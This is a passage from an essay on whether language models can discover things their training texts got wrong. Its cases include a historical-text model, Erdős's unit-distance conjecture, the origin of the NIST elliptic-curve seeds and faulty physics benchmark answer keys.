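The second problem is that the judge was a modern model. To make Talkie follow instructions, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers during training, and then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the project, that this could introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues agree that this training shaped Talkie's behaviour, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of modern web lists afterwards. In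 a test of discovery, a modern judge could reward answers that sound like modern physics and so teach the model what it was supposed to find. The team hopes to use historical models as judges in future, which would remove the modern influence, but those judges would share the model's errors.

These confounds make the results so far weak evidence either way. Small models and badly scanned text make failure likely even if a stronger model could succeed, while leaks and modern judges can make recall look like discovery. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Current models are far more capable, so a fair version of the relativity test may have to wait for methods that learn more from less text.

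### Can a language model invent new assumptions?

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail the relativity test for a deeper reason. The argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. If rain wets the street and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and infers a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. If the street is wet, then perhaps it has rained.

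Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton's theory was wrong. The unexplained part of the precession of Mercury's orbit was 43 arcseconds per century, less than one ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels around the Sun in that time. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had little error left to reduce, and adding a planet would have been an easier way to do it than changing the theory of space and time. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because it starts from assumptions and can't supply them.

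Zahavy concedes that a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also find the mistake that led Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations for two years. It could detect that a constant speed of light, which the equations of electromagnetism imply, conflicts with Newton's universal time. But the model would still have to choose the assumption that resolves the conflict, which is a different task from finding it.

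Einstein got his assumption by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects the physicist releases appear to fall, as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically the same. Zahavy thinks this depended on remembered physical sensation, which language models lack, and proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in.

The evidence that sensation was necessary comes largely from Einstein's own account of how he thought. That account may show how he reached the idea, but it doesn't show that this was the only way to reach it. People can follow the argument about the box from a written description, and a corpus from 1906 would contain many descriptions of falling objects. Zahavy's concession about contradictions also means that a model could have a reason to look for new assumptions even when the old ones predict well.

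Others have begun to test abduction, the inference of hidden explanations, more directly. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) describe language models' ability to do this as poorly understood, and their title, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, suggests a pessimistic view of it.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue more broadly that an AI system trained to imitate human thought will inherit its mistakes. A system trained on examples from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by the actions of spirits, and one trained on examples from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system that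 can't test its ideas against the world, however sophisticated, will only echo existing knowledge. They want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

On this view, such a system is like the navigator with the shifted chart, who needed a sighting of the stars. But Einstein ran no new experiment to find general relativity, and its first confirmation came from measurements of Mercury that astronomers had already published. Observations were necessary, but he could use ones other people had made, and a corpus can contain good observations alongside a bad theory.

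Silver and Sutton also use "experience" broadly. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. On this reading, a model can get experience of mathematics without contact with the physical world.

### A conjecture that most mathematicians believed

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other. Each point away from the edge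 then has twelve others at that distance, which makes about 6n pairs.

With more points and well-chosen spacings, the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs should stay below

n^(1+δ)

once n is large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the conjecture by finding arrangements that exceed this bound. Nan (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, a Chinese news report, reports OpenAI's explanation for why people had missed them. Most mathematicians assumed Erdős was right and spent decades looking for a proof, whereas the model tried many directions that seemed absurd. It combined discrete geometry, the problem's own field, with algebraic number theory, which few specialists in discrete geometry know well.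 Even a shortened version of its reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words.

OpenAI had an interest in describing the result this way, but outside mathematicians agreed that it was important. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems and had publicly criticized an earlier OpenAI announcement, credited the new result to the model's persistence with approaches that people would have thought not worth their time. He also stressed that human researchers had taken part.

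Garland (2026) notes in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that AI companies have plenty to gain from scientific breakthroughs, which is a good reason to ask them for proof. In this case mathematicians could read the proof, and Hulick (2026) reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct. Its validity depends on the axioms of mathematics and the steps of the proof, and the conjecture's popularity affected neither.

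The model reached its result through reasoning and search, without new data. Its texts had misled people only mildly, though. They presented the conjecture as unproved, so the model did not have to reject anything they stated as fact. It had to overcome a shortage of attempts in the right direction. The model probably learned the necessary number theory from its corpus and combined it with geometry in a way that no source had.

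This case does not contradict Zahavy's claim about physics, because a refutation needs no new axioms and Zahavy says invention in mathematics may work differently. It does show that a language model can succeed with approaches its corpus does not favour. The case fits Silver and Sutton's argument only if checked mathematics counts as experience. The model had probably practised on many problems with verifiable rewards, although researchers still dispute how far such training creates new abilities.

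### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Elliptic-curve cryptography secures much of the world's digital communication. Everyone who uses a standard curve relies on the same public constants, so whoever chooses them might pick a curve with a secret weakness. To guard against this, designers start with an arbitrary number, called a seed, and turn it into a constant with a scrambling function, called a hash. This makes it hard to aim for a particular curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and did not explain where they came from. Some cryptographers suspected a backdoor. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that they had reason for suspicion because the NSA put a backdoor in a different cryptographic tool.

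The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made each seed by hashing an English sentence, which he later forgot. By one recollection, the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda then offered a $12,288 prize for cracking the seeds and presented the task as a password-cracking challenge in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

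In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the story about sentences and that Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds had come from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

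In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to check this. When the generator starts from the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd number it produces is the seed for P-256, one of the standard curves. The match is too unlikely to be luck. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, and the theory could produce only about 6 × 10¹¹ of them, allowing 10,000 numbers for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the theory were false, the chance that one of these would match a particular published seed would be about 4 in 10³⁷.

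The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions.

The texts contained a false account based on people's memories, but they also contained the seeds, which the real process had produced and nobody's memory could alter. Beyond these texts, Claude needed only the right hypothesis, which a fairly small computer search could then confirm. More computing power would not have helped the human searchers, because they were looking for a sentence that never existed.

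Leaving the story out of the question may have helped, because hints can strongly bias models towards a suggested answer. Claude had probably read the story in training, because it was on the web, but nothing in the prompt drew attention to it. Anthropic could test how much this mattered by giving the same model the same problem with the story included.

The discovery counts against the broadest version of Zahavy's argument. Claude knew how random number generators work and inferred the starting times that would explain the seeds, which is abduction by Peirce's definition. The discovery doesn't refute the narrower claim about new concepts, because drand48 was a standard tool that any programmer could look up.

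The discovery also weakened the suspicion of a backdoor. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a hidden weakness by choosing among about 2⁷⁰ (roughly 10²¹) seeds. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had only about a billion choices, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first sixteen suitable curves for each.

### When the answer key is wrong

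The reference answers in examinations can be wrong too. Leading models had scored poorly on physics benchmarks even though physicists found them capable in practice. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led study, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts review answers that graders had marked wrong on six benchmarks. Of 250 such answers, only 12 contained real physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

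The other answers had been marked wrong for several reasons. On a question about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how they were written and gave no credit. Some questions left out a necessary assumption, and some keys were wrong.

Only the wrong answer keys resemble false statements in a corpus, and only loosely, because the model may never have read them. In those cases the model, sometimes using tools, reasoned its way to an answer that the question's author had missed. The experts checked these answers by working through the physics themselves.

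The figure of 12 in 250 is not the model's error rate, because on four of the six benchmarks the experts audited only questions where graders had marked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions have faulty answer keys, and that the model makes a random mistake one time in ten on the other 90. If it attempts each question four times, all ten faulty questions would enter the audit, but the chance that any sound question would is below 1%. The auditors would almost certainly find no physics errors, even though the model gets 10% of its attempts at sound questions wrong.

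The corrected scores are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on 116. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, it rose from 32.3% on 70 problems to 87.5% on the 54 that remained. Most of the CritPt gain came from better grading. The model scored 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 problems that the experts audited when its answers were graded against solutions the experts had derived themselves.

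Faulty answer keys would do more damage if used as training rewards, because they would train the model to repeat the examiner's mistakes. Even a reward computed by a program would be no more accurate than the people who wrote the key.

John Sous, one of the study's leaders, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks interesting physics begins earlier, when someone meets something confusing and has to build a model of it. He says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out research from start to finish. His view is close to Zahavy's distinction between deriving consequences and finding assumptions, but Sous doesn't claim that language models can't find assumptions.

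His colleague Logan Wright is trying to give models the kind of experience Silver and Sutton recommend. In one of Wright's experiments, Claude controls the shape of laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the results. One night can produce results that would take a person a week. The atom's responses are data that no corpus contains, so they could expose an error that every textbook shared.
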